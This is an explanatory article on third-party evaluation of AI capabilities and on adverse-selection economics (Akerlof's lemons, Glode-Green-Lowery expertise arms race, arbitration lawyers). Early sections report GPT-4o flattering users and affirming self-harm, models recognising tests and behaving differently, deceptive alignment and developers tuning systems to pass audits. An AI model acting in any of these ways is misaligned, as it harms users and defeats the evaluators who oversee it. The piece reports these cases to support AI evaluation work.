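# Third-party evaluation of AI capabilities under rapid capability jumps and adverse selection

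## What is third-party evaluation of AI, and what is adverse selection?

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing of an AI system, or the checking of its developer's claims, by an organisation that did not build it. A developer is a company that trains and releases AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It knows how it trained a system, what it tried in its own tests and which results it left out. The businesses that buy the system, the insurers that cover them and the governments that regulate it know much less, and third-party evaluators exist to narrow the difference. One of the main problems that unequal knowledge can cause is what economists call adverse selection, in which the better-informed party accepts a deal mainly when it is bad for the other side.

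Terms in AI testing don't yet have settled meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. "Verification" means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. An "audit" is a systematic examination by a qualified party that ends with a stated degree of assurance. According to the paper, third parties at the end of 2025 mostly evaluated capabilities and, increasingly, propensities, such as a system's tendency to deceive.

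### Capabilities, elicitation and lower bounds

A capability evaluation tests what a system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition is hard to apply because testers see only what the system did and can't directly observe whether it tried.

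In a recent case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public would get from them.

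Switching off safeguards is part of elicitation, which means getting a system to perform at its best. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the usual methods: prompt engineering (careful wording of the instructions), fine-tuning (further training) and giving the system tools. The reviewers gave that developer half marks on this point because it had not shown that its elicitation would match the efforts of someone trying to misuse the system.

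*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that on certain agentic tasks (tasks in which the system takes a series of actions by itself), differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions. A score reported without describing the elicitation therefore tells readers more about the test set-up than about the model. *Frontier Lag* makes this criticism of most academic work on capabilities.

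A test result is usually a lower bound on what a system can do. Completing a task shows that the system can do it, but a system may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the tester worded the instructions badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that the test tasks may be too narrow, and that people outside the laboratory may find approaches that no evaluator tried. Precautions must therefore cover at least the capabilities that a test has demonstrated, but nobody can say with confidence how much further they should go. METR has outlined research to quantify the "safety margin" that evaluators should add for improvements made after a test.

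The worst behaviour found in testing is likewise only a lower bound on the worst that a system might do, as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily the model flattered and agreed with people, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Some models can now also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

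Scores can also be too high. A model's training data may have included the test questions, and Casper and colleagues report consistent gaps between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and what they do reliably in real work. So one test can understate what a determined user could get a system to do and overstate how well the system will serve an ordinary customer.

### Who evaluates, and for whom

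In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) sort auditors by their distance from the developer. The developer's own staff are closest, followed by outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and then by independent outsiders such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups.

METR and Apollo Research both started as nonprofits. METR builds tests of how much AI agents can do without human help, and it has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models commit sabotage. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes an initial focus on deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developer's goals but has others. The paper also discusses the risks of auditing, including false confidence and developers tuning their systems to pass the audit. AISI, a government institute, and its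 American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Private audit bodies are the least developed kind. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in the full sense, with deep access to a company's non-public information, did not yet exist. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They cite an underwriting standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Brundage's co-authors include staff of AIUC, METR and Apollo Research, so part of the case for more auditing comes from people who would carry it out.

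Most evaluators get the same access as any paying user. A few get more, and those with the most access, called embedded evaluators, have staff working inside the developer. Developers usually grant this extra access under a private contract, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluator's findings.

Several groups still rely on the findings. Customers use them to decide what to buy, since few hospitals or banks could test a frontier model themselves. Insurers need data on new and possibly catastrophic risks, and some exclude harm from AI altogether because they lack it. Investors want to know what liabilities they are taking on. Regulators need to know whether a system has crossed a threshold that requires action. The public bears much of the risk, but has no contract with any of the parties and little ability to investigate.

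### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains adverse selection with the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price.

In his example, put into dollars, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. A car that its owner values at $1,000 is worth $1,500 to a buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off. The $500 difference is the gains from trade, which is the total benefit of the deal to both sides, and the price determines only how they split it.

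The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and so $1,500 to a buyer. Suppose buyers start by offering $1,500. Owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars still for sale are worth $750 on average to their owners and $1,125 to a buyer, who would lose $375 on an average purchase. Buyers therefore cut the offer, and the best of the remaining cars leave the market.

| Price offered | Average value to the owners who would sell | Average value of those cars to a buyer |
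|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $750 | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | $563 | $844 |
| $844 | $422 | $633 |
| $633 | $316 | $475 |

At any price p, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to a buyer. Since 3p/4 is always less than p, no price is low enough for cars to sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The market fails because sellers know more than buyers, not because of ignorance as such. Akerlof compared it with a market in which sellers are as ignorant as buyers. There, if the buyers have enough money, all the cars change hands and the average gain is $500 a car.

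Real markets seldom vanish so completely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, has a version with only two qualities that makes it easier to see when a market survives. Say that a good car is worth H to a buyer and a bad one L, that a share λ of all cars are bad, and (a simplification) that every car is worth g less to its owner than to a buyer. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay at most the average, H − λ(H − L). Owners of good cars want at least H − g. They leave the market when

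λ(H − L) > g,

that is, when the share of lemons times the value spread is larger than the gains from trade. Take half the cars as lemons and a gain of $10 on each. With good cars worth $100 to buyers and bad ones $84, the average is $92, owners of good cars want $90, and everything can sell. Let the bad cars be worth $60 instead. The average falls to $80 and the good cars disappear, although each sale would still create the same $10.

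The buyer can also be the informed side. Akerlof's other main example is medical insurance for people over 65, who know their health better than an insurer does. As the premium rises, the healthiest drop out and the average customer gets sicker, which pushes the premium up again. In a 1956 American survey he cites, hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 per cent of those over 65.

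Brundage and colleagues see the same danger among AI developers. A careful developer spends more on safety work, a less careful one can make similar claims while spending less, and a customer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay the careful one's price. Akerlof noticed that a merchant who can recognise a good car and guarantee it may earn as much as the full difference between what the car is worth to the buyer and to the seller. A third-party evaluator offers a similar skill. The analogy is imperfect because a car's owner knows how it runs, while a developer's own tests also give only lower bounds on its model's capabilities.

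### Expertise that pays without producing

Two ideas from game theory help in judging the collective value of such skill. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome need not be good.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Its name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept quiet. For a business example, suppose two companies are splitting $100 and each can hire an expert negotiator for $20. If neither hires one, they get $50 each. If only one does, it wins $80 and keeps $60 after the fee, while the other gets $20. If both do, they split the money evenly and keep $30 each after the fee. Each company does better by hiring, whether the other hires ($30 instead of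 $20) or not ($60 instead of $50). So both hire, and together they spend $40 without changing the split.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found something similar with knowledge itself. He imagined an economy with one good, corn, and at first no production. Everyone holds 100 units now and will receive 200 next year if the year is good, or 80 if it is poor. People can trade two kinds of claims on next year's corn. One pays one unit only if the year is good and costs 0.3 units of today's corn. The other pays one unit only if the year is poor and costs 0.5 units of today's corn.

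Now suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. His 80 poor-year claims are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so he sells them for 40 units and buys 133 more good-year claims. He ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so his extra corn comes from his neighbours. If everyone had heard the forecast at once, prices would have moved immediately and each person would have kept the same 200. Hirshleifer concluded that the community as a whole should be willing to pay nothing for the forecast.

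The answer changes when people can use the news to change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can invest one unit of corn and must choose whether it returns 2.5 units in a good year or in a poor year. At the old prices, the poor-year investment pays better. If everyone hears that the year will be good, they all switch to the good-year investment, and the community has more to eat. If only one man knows, production doesn't change, because he can still sell poor-year claims at the old price and so keeps investing for a poor year that he knows will not come.

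For AI evaluation, it therefore matters who learns a result and what they can do with it. A public report that leads a developer to fix a fault before release resembles the shared forecast in the economy with production. Expertise that a party keeps to itself to get a better price looks more like the secret. But Hirshleifer assumed perfect markets, in which trade never fails, and he allowed that information might have a wider value where it repairs an imperfect one. In Akerlof's car market trade does fail, and a reliable inspection that both sides could see would bring back sales that had stopped. The two papers therefore support different conclusions about whether spending on expertise is wasted.

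This raises two questions. The first is whether the spending cancels out, as the negotiators' fees did, when developers and the parties who deal with them all pay to know more. A 2012 finance model by Vincent Glode, Richard Green and Richard Lowery gives conditions under which it does. The second is whether a sudden rise in uncertainty about what AI systems can do can make deals or oversight fail, even when both sides would gain from them.

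## Why might two sides invest in expertise that cancels out?

The two companies that each hired a $20 negotiator ended up with the same split and $40 less between them. That example assumed that a negotiator wins a bigger share. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) derives the bigger share from what a trader knows about the asset's value. Its motivating example is financial firms, which hired highly trained people before the 2008 crisis to design, value and trade complicated securities, even though a firm that knows too much can scare off the trading partners it depends on. Traders in this model choose how much expertise to pay for, whereas a car owner in Akerlof's market inevitably learns how the car runs.

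### One offer and an informed answer

A seller owns an asset worth v to him, where v is either high (H) or low (L) with equal probability. The value spread σ is H − L. The asset is worth v + 2Δ to the buyer, perhaps because he has a client who will overpay for it or because it offsets a risk he already carries. So both sides know that a sale creates gains from trade of 2Δ, whatever v is. Both care only about their average gain.

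The buyer, as proposer, names one price, and the seller, as responder, accepts or rejects it. Before answering, the seller sees a signal, which is either good news (the value is high) or bad news (the value is low). The signal is correct with probability ½ + e, where e is the seller's expertise and ranges from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to ½ (always right). The buyer sees no signal, but he knows how expert the seller is.

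Write m for the average value, halfway between H and L. A seller with good news thinks the asset is worth

(½ + e)H + (½ − e)L = m + eσ,

and a seller with bad news thinks it is worth m − eσ. Each kind of news comes half the time.

With no expertise, the seller always values the asset at m, so the buyer offers m, the seller accepts, and the buyer takes the whole gain of 2Δ. Once the seller has some expertise, a seller with good news rejects an offer of m, and one with bad news accepts it. The buyer would then get the asset only when he could have paid less, and he has two better choices than offering m.

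**The low offer** is m − eσ, the least that a seller with bad news will take. The seller accepts it half the time. The buyer then pays m − eσ for something worth m − eσ + 2Δ to him, a gain of 2Δ, so he gains Δ on average. The seller gains nothing. The other half of the time there is no sale, and the gains from trade are lost.

**The high offer** is m + eσ, the least that a seller with good news will take. A seller with bad news will take it too, so the sale always goes through. The asset is worth m + 2Δ to the buyer on average, so on average he gains 2Δ − eσ and the seller gains eσ.

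No other price makes sense. Anything between the two attracts the same sellers as the low offer and costs more. A price above the high offer pays extra for a sale that was already certain, and below the low offer nobody sells. So the buyer makes the high offer as long as 2Δ − eσ is at least Δ, which means

e ≤ Δ/σ.

Glode and colleagues use σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2 in their numerical example. If the units are millions of dollars, the asset is worth either nothing or $1 million to the seller, and always $0.4 million more to the buyer. (The seller's gain below assumes that a buyer who is indifferent makes the high offer.)

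| Seller's expertise (e) | Signal correct | High offer | Buyer's gain from the high offer | Buyer's average gain from the low offer | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Up to e = 0.2, more expertise gets the seller a better price. He accepts the high offer whatever his signal was, so he never uses what he knows. He earns eσ only because the buyer expects him to refuse a lower price after good news. Glode and colleagues liken his expertise to an expensive divorce lawyer, whom one spouse hires partly to deter the other spouse's lawyer.

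This deterrent works only if the buyer can see it, and the model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's level of expertise. Suppose instead that the buyer mistook an expert seller for an amateur and offered m. The seller would refuse after good news and accept after bad news, gaining eσ. His average gain would be ½eσ, half of what a visible expert gets, and half the sales would fail.

A trader can also have too much expertise. At e = 0.3, the buyer would have to give up so much to make the sale certain that he switches to the low offer, and the seller's gain drops from 0.2 to zero. Traders in the model want to look well informed, but only up to a limit of Δ/σ, which falls as the value spread grows.

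The same limit on expertise applies if the seller makes the offer and the buyer has the signal, because the seller sets a price low enough for a buyer with bad news to accept.

### Why both sides pay for it

Suppose now that two firms, i and j, choose their expertise before they meet. Neither knows yet which of them will make the offer, but both are equally likely to. This assumption fits dealers in financial markets, who sometimes need to trade urgently and sometimes respond to someone else who does. Expertise e costs c(e), and each additional unit costs more than the last.

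As responder, firm i gains e_iσ. As proposer, it keeps 2Δ − e_jσ, since it has to pay for the other firm's expertise. The average of the two is

Δ + ½σ(e_i − e_j),

provided that neither firm goes over the limit. Firm i's own expertise affects only what it earns as responder, and firm j's expertise affects only what firm i keeps as proposer. The best choice for one firm is therefore the same whatever the other does. Glode and colleagues point out that military arms races usually differ in this respect, because a state that is already far ahead has less reason to buy more weapons.

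An extra unit of expertise earns a firm ½σ per deal on average. A firm keeps investing until the next unit costs more than that, or until its expertise reaches Δ/σ, beyond which it would lose its whole gain as responder. If the marginal cost at that limit is still no more than ½σ, both firms invest up to Δ/σ. Then e_i − e_j is zero, and each firm earns Δ per deal before the cost of investing, the same as if neither had invested. Each firm's gain as responder is offset by its loss as proposer, so both end up worse off by the amount they spent on expertise.

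In the paper's example, each firm pays 5e² once for expertise of level e and then trades in every period. A discount factor of 0.9 means that money one period away counts for 90% of money today, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. An extra unit of expertise adds ½ per deal to a firm's income, or 5 over its lifetime. The marginal cost, 10e, reaches only 2 at the upper limit of e = 0.2, so both firms choose that limit and pay 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Each earns an average of 0.2 per deal, or 2 over its lifetime.

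The lifetime gain of one firm, after paying for its expertise, depends on both choices:

| | Other firm chooses e = 0 | Other firm chooses e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| This firm chooses e = 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| This firm chooses e = 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A firm that alone forgoes expertise saves 0.2 but loses the better price it would have got when responding. That price was worth an extra 0.2 in half of its deals, which averages 0.1 per deal, or 1 over the firm's lifetime. Investing is the better choice whatever the other firm does, but both firms would prefer the 2.0 each they would get if neither invested to the 1.8 they get when both do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

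The waste here is a tenth of what the firms earn from trading, but it could be larger. At a cost of 12.5e², both firms would still choose e = 0.2, and each would pay 0.5, a quarter of its earnings. If expertise were even more expensive, they would buy so much less of it that their total spending would fall, so a quarter is the most they can waste with a cost curve of this shape. Firms also buy more expertise when they expect many deals. If they expected to trade only once, each would stop at e = 0.05, because a single deal repays very little expertise.

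The advantage cancels because the firms are alike. If one could afford e = 0.2 and the other only 0.1, they would earn 0.25 and 0.15 per deal, and the better-informed firm would stay ahead. If one side always made the offers and the other always answered, the responder's expertise would move money to the responder. Glode and colleagues expect similar imbalances in real markets, where a party that seldom trades complex securities has little reason to pay for the skill of valuing them. The more expert side then gains from the spending, though the two sides together still gain nothing.

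In Glode and colleagues' model, a firm knows whether it faces an investment bank or a town's pension fund, but not how that party behaved in earlier deals. They call this an important limitation and say they can't tell which way reputation would change the results. A reputation for fair dealing would make expertise less necessary as a deterrent, while a reputation for hard bargaining could act as a deterrent itself and put deals at risk, as expertise does.

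### When the proposer is informed too

So far only the responder, the seller, has had a signal. If the proposer, the buyer, has one too, his offer reveals part of what he knows, since a low bid suggests bad news. Trade can then be certain only if buyers offer the same price whether their news is good or bad, because if the seller were willing to accept two different prices, every buyer would offer the lower one.

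Glode and colleagues show that both kinds of buyer can settle on the old high offer, m plus the seller's expertise times σ. Average gains are then the same as before, and so is the reason to invest. But the limit is tighter, because a buyer who has had bad news knows that he is overpaying and is more tempted to bid low. With e_s for the seller's expertise and e_b for the buyer's, trade is certain only if

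(e_s + e_b) / (½ − 2e_s e_b) ≤ 2Δ/σ.

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2, two equally expert firms reach this limit at about e = 0.096, less than half the earlier figure. Each signal is then right about 60% of the time instead of 70%.

This version is closer to real bargaining, but its conclusion is less secure because it has several equilibria. In some of them, neither firm invests much, because each expects its partners to respond to extra expertise with offers that leave it worse off. Glode and colleagues rule these out by assuming that traders draw only credible conclusions from an unexpected move, and that they settle on an outcome without lost sales whenever a credible one exists. Without both assumptions, the model doesn't show that the race must happen.

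The exact form of the signal seems to matter less. In an earlier version of the paper, Glode, Green and Lowery (2010) write that a race would also arise if expertise made it cheaper to find out the value or raised the chance of knowing it outright.

### Lawyers in arbitration

A bank's gains from expertise in a private negotiation are hard to observe. Disputes in which each side may or may not have a lawyer are easier to study, and Glode and colleagues cite a working paper on them, *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1993). Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) is a later version with the same title and more data.

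The main evidence in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2012) comes from New Jersey, where the police and firefighters may not strike. From 1978 to 1995, if a union and a town couldn't agree on pay, the default procedure was final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a wage increase, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. The sides chose the arbitrator from a list of seven names. Each side could remove three names and ranked the rest, so an arbitrator known to favour one side would get little work. The people who represented the two sides in arbitration were mostly lawyers, with some labour specialists, professors and accountants.

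Ashenfelter and colleagues sorted 814 cases by who had a lawyer, and set the results beside three earlier studies of other disputes:

| Dispute, and outcome for the side named | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissal grievances: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
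| Civil claims in Pittsburgh: share of the claim that the plaintiff receives | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Child custody in two California counties: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In New Jersey, employers won 30 percentage points more often when only they had a lawyer and 22 points less often when only the union had one. When both sides had lawyers, employers won 45% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 41% when neither did.

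In the 620 cases for which the researchers had both offers, a lawyer still improved either side's chances by about 25 points after they adjusted for those offers. They made this adjustment because sides with lawyers might have made more reasonable offers. They estimated that a union's lawyer raised the pay increase that arbitrators thought fair by 2.1 percentage points, and that an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.5. A permanent rise of one per cent was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time, while a lawyer cost the union about $5,000 per case and the employer up to $15,000. They estimated that a lawyer was well worth the money to either side once the dispute covered five to ten employees.

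Over the years, the two sides came to behave as these figures suggest they should. Both had lawyers in 44% of cases from 1978 to 1983 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995. By the end, each side used one in roughly 90% of cases. Employers did most of the catching up, and Ashenfelter and Dahl found signs that they learned from losing. Among employers that had faced a represented union without a representative of their own, those that lost were 26 percentage points more likely to hire one the next time than those that won.

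Ashenfelter and Dahl also tested whether each side's best choice is independent of what the other side does, as it is in both their account of arbitration and the trading model. After they controlled for the year, the size of the town and the kind of contract, whether one side hired a representative was almost uncorrelated with whether the other did. A representative also seemed to be worth about the same whether or not the other side had one, although their estimate of this is imprecise.

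None of this comes from an experiment. If lawyers turn away weak cases, or if people with strong cases are more likely to hire them, the table overstates how much lawyers help. The custody figures are the most doubtful, since a father who hires a lawyer may be one who wants custody. Ashenfelter and colleagues think the problem is smaller in pay disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They also cite studies that randomly offered lawyers to people such as tenants and young people accused of offences. These studies mostly found that the offer helped, but they provided lawyers to only one side, so they support the claim that a lawyer helps the side that has one without testing whether the benefit cancels out when both sides do.

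Employers won only 39% of the New Jersey cases, which Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl attribute to unions having lawyers more often (in 83% of cases, against 62% for employers). Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025) reanalyzed the cases in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* and estimate that unions were more afraid of losing and so made more moderate offers, which arbitrators tend to choose. This is a serious rival explanation for the overall win rate, but it less easily explains why employers won 19% of cases when only the union had a lawyer and 71% when only the employer did.

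In Pittsburgh, lawyers' fees can be compared directly with the awards. If a plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of the award, plaintiffs keep about 43% of their claim when both sides have lawyers, 60% when neither does, and 24% when only the defendant does. Plaintiffs therefore keep more by hiring a lawyer when the defendant has one. When the defendant doesn't, they keep 55% with a lawyer and 60% without, so on these numbers it is slightly better not to hire one, and the dilemma is not quite complete.

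Lawyers may also have done some good in New Jersey at first. Between 1978 and 1983, the two sides' offers were about 0.6 percentage points closer together when the employer had a lawyer, perhaps because lawyers talked inexperienced employers out of hopeless positions. This difference had disappeared by 1984. Some unions and employers escape the dilemma by signing contracts that provide for "expedited arbitration" of minor grievances, where usually neither side may bring a lawyer.

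This evidence gives more support to the trading model's claim that the two sides' expertise cancels out than to the mechanism the model proposes. A lawyer in arbitration openly tries to persuade a third person, who must decide, whereas a trader's knowledge works as a threat that he never carries out. An arbitrator also always reaches a decision, so the two sides can waste no more than their fees, but traders can lose the deal.

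### If the expertise is also useful

Glode and colleagues acknowledge that expertise can do more than improve a bargaining position. They say they only assume it has no social value, and they list ways real financial expertise could raise the gains from trade: it can match sellers with the buyers who value an asset most, find better ways to share risk, and make prices more accurate, which helps companies decide what to build.

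Glode and colleagues reply by adding a second source of income. Suppose that expertise e also earns a firm r(e) in every period from work unrelated to trading, such as advising clients on risk. This income acts like a discount on expertise, so the firm has at least as much reason as before to invest up to Δ/σ. If the other work pays well enough, the firm will invest more than that. It will then be so well informed that its partners make only low offers, and half of the deals in which it responds will fail even in calm times. They conclude that other benefits strengthen the race and make failed deals at least as common.

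This is a convincing account of what firms will do, but a weaker argument that they spend too much. Suppose the useful work in the example above earns 0.1e per period, and that this income equals its full value to society. The best level for everyone is then e = 0.1, but the firms still choose 0.2. At that level the useful work is worth 0.2 over a lifetime and costs 0.2, so the race leaves no net benefit. But if the useful work earns 0.2e per period, the best level is 0.2, which is what the firms choose, so they waste nothing.

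Expertise beyond the limit may still be worthwhile. At the limit, the proposer gains Δ from either offer, so the firm that chose to know more bears the entire loss from failed deals. It will accept that loss only if its other income is larger. Whether there is too much expertise therefore depends on how much of the last dollar spent on it is productive, which the model does not determine.

*The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (Kurlat, 2019) tries to measure how much of the return to expertise is a gain to society. In its model, some owners have good assets and others have bad ones, and banks use expertise to tell them apart. Since banks can't reject every bad asset, they pay less for all assets, and some owners of good assets refuse to sell, as in Akerlof's market. A more expert bank buys more of the good assets, so more of their owners sell. These extra sales benefit society, but the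 bank's profit can be larger than that benefit because part of the profit is only a transfer from others.

Kurlat calculates the ratio of the social value of a little more expertise to its private value. If the ratio is 1 or higher, private spending is not excessive. In the basic trading model, the ratio is zero by assumption. For underwriting junk bonds (bonds from companies with a high risk of default), he finds a ratio of 0.16, so about 16 cents of the last dollar that underwriters earn from expertise is new value. Since firms spend until the last dollar spent earns them only a dollar, marginal spending on expertise in that market destroys value.

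An earlier draft, Kurlat (2016), estimated a better ratio for venture capital, between 0.64 and 0.83, than for junk bonds, between 0.09 and 0.26. One likely reason is that venture capitalists help decide which companies get built, so their knowledge is more like the forecast in Hirshleifer's economy with production. The estimates depend on Kurlat's model and on some unusual events. For example, he worked out how the junk bond market responds to new money partly from what happened around the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert. The estimates also concern only the last dollar, and an industry may be worth having even if its last dollar is wasteful.

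Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, model firms that divide their resources between creating value and capturing value from others. In their model, when technology improves across a whole industry, for example through cheaper data processing, firms move a disproportionate share of their resources into capturing value. Glode and Ordoñez apply this result to the rise of high-frequency trading, in which firms use fast computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second.

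## Why can a jump in uncertainty stop deals that would benefit both sides?

Firms in the trading model buy expertise up to the limit Δ/σ, the most they can have while their partners still make offers that are sure to succeed. This race for expertise wastes money but doesn't prevent any deals. But the limit depends on the value spread σ, and firms choose their expertise before they know σ. Glode and colleagues therefore add a second state of the world, in which the spread widens after the firms have invested.

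### When the spread widens

In normal times, the high and low values are σ apart. With probability π, this spread jumps to θσ, where θ is greater than 1. Both sides know whether it has jumped when they bargain, and a sale creates gains of 2Δ either way.

The proposer makes the same comparison as before, with θσ in place of σ. The high offer, which a responder accepts whatever his news, leaves the proposer 2Δ − eθσ on average. The low offer leaves him Δ. He makes the high offer only if

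e ≤ Δ/(θσ).

Even a tiny jump in uncertainty puts firms that chose e = Δ/σ over the limit. Proposers then switch to the low offer, responders with good news refuse it, and half the deals fail.

In the running example (σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2, in millions of dollars), suppose that the spread grows by half, so that θ = 1.5:

| | Normal times | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Value spread | 1 | 1.5 |
| Highest expertise at which every deal succeeds | 0.2 | 0.133 |
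| Expertise the firms have | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proposer's gain from the high offer | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Proposer's average gain from the low offer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Responder's average gain | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of deals that succeed | All | Half |

The proposer gains 0.2 with or without the jump. The responder's gain, which came from his expertise, falls from 0.2 to zero. For a firm that is equally likely to play either role, the average gain per deal therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Over the long run, a fraction π/2 of all deals fail, and the two sides together lose an average of πΔ per deal.

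Firms are this fragile only if they have invested in expertise right up to the limit. If expertise cost five times as much as in the example, or 25e², firms would stop at about e = 0.1, and the spread would have to more than double before any deal failed. Glode and colleagues use this to explain why financial crises tend to start in newer parts of the industry. An asset must be hard enough to value that firms invest heavily in valuing it, and then a surprise must make its value much less certain. Their two examples are the hedge fund LTCM, which failed after Russia's default in 1998, and the market in mortgage-backed securities, which failed after house prices fell across the United States.

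If the buyer making the offer also has a signal, fewer deals fail. Just past the limit, buyers bid high on good news and low on bad news. A sale then fails only when the buyer has bad news and the seller has good news, which happens with probability ¼ − e_b e_s. At the expertise the firms would choose in this version of the example, about 24% of deals fail instead of half.

### Why firms take the risk

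A firm that foresees the jump could protect itself by stopping at Δ/(θσ), the level that is safe in both states. Proposition 1, the paper's main result, is that it won't if the jump is unlikely enough. Suppose expertise is cheap enough for firms to go up to the limit when there are no jumps, which in a single deal means c′(Δ/σ) < σ/2. Then for every θ > 1 there is a probability π_θ > 0 such that all firms still choose Δ/σ whenever π < π_θ.

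The proof compares what a responder earns at the two levels. With the high level of expertise, he earns Δ in normal times and nothing after a jump. With the safe level he earns only Δ/θ in normal times, but he earns Δ after a jump, because the high offer is then still worth making. A firm responds in half its deals, so the high level pays better if

½[(1 − π)(Δ − Δ/θ) − πΔ] > c(Δ/σ) − c(Δ/(θσ)).

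Solving for π gives one ceiling on the probability of a jump:

π < [(1 − 1/θ)Δ − 2(c(Δ/σ) − c(Δ/(θσ)))] / [(2 − 1/θ)Δ].

The second ceiling is 1 − (2/σ)c′(Δ/σ). Above it, normal times would be too rare to justify acquiring the last unit of expertise. The threshold π_θ is the lower of the two ceilings.

In the example, a firm pays 5e² once and then trades in every period, with future income worth ten times one period's income. With θ = 1.5, the high level earns it 1 − π over its lifetime as a responder and costs 0.2. The safe level earns it ⅔ + ⅓π and costs about 0.09. The two are equally good when π is one in six. The same calculation for other jumps gives:

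| Size of the jump (θ) | Firms keep the high level if a jump is less likely than |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 29% |

These probabilities apply to each period, and each period's draw is independent of the last, so firms in the example will accept that deals fail quite often. They tolerate large jumps more readily than small ones for two reasons. Once a jump takes a firm over the limit, its size makes no further difference, because the responder's gain is already zero. And guarding against a large jump would mean giving up much more expertise, and therefore much more income in normal times.

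Larger gains from trade make firms more cautious. With a 5% chance of a 20% jump, firms in the example choose the risky level when Δ is below about 0.35. Above that, the limit Δ/σ is so high that the last units of expertise are expensive, and firms do better to save the money and keep their deals.

The choice of expertise level is another prisoner's dilemma. With θ = 1.5 and a 10% chance of a jump, each firm ends up with 1.7 over its lifetime if all choose the high level, about 1.91 if all choose the safe level, and 2 if none has any expertise. But a firm that chose the safe level while the others chose the high level would end up with only about 1.61. When all choose the high level, each firm loses 0.2 to the cost of expertise and 0.1 to failed deals, compared with having no expertise.

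### Why shared ignorance does no harm

Uncertainty can stop a deal only when one side has an advantage in knowledge. If neither side has any expertise, every deal succeeds, whether the spread is 1 or 100. The condition for certain trade is eσ ≤ Δ, where eσ, expertise multiplied by the spread, is the amount by which good news raises the responder's estimate of the value. This amount is zero when he has no expertise.

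In Glode and colleagues' model, experts also know less after a jump in uncertainty, but they are "just less mystified than their counterparties." Deals in 2008 could therefore have failed because the most expert firms knew more than their counterparties, even though many of those firms seemed as bewildered as everyone else.

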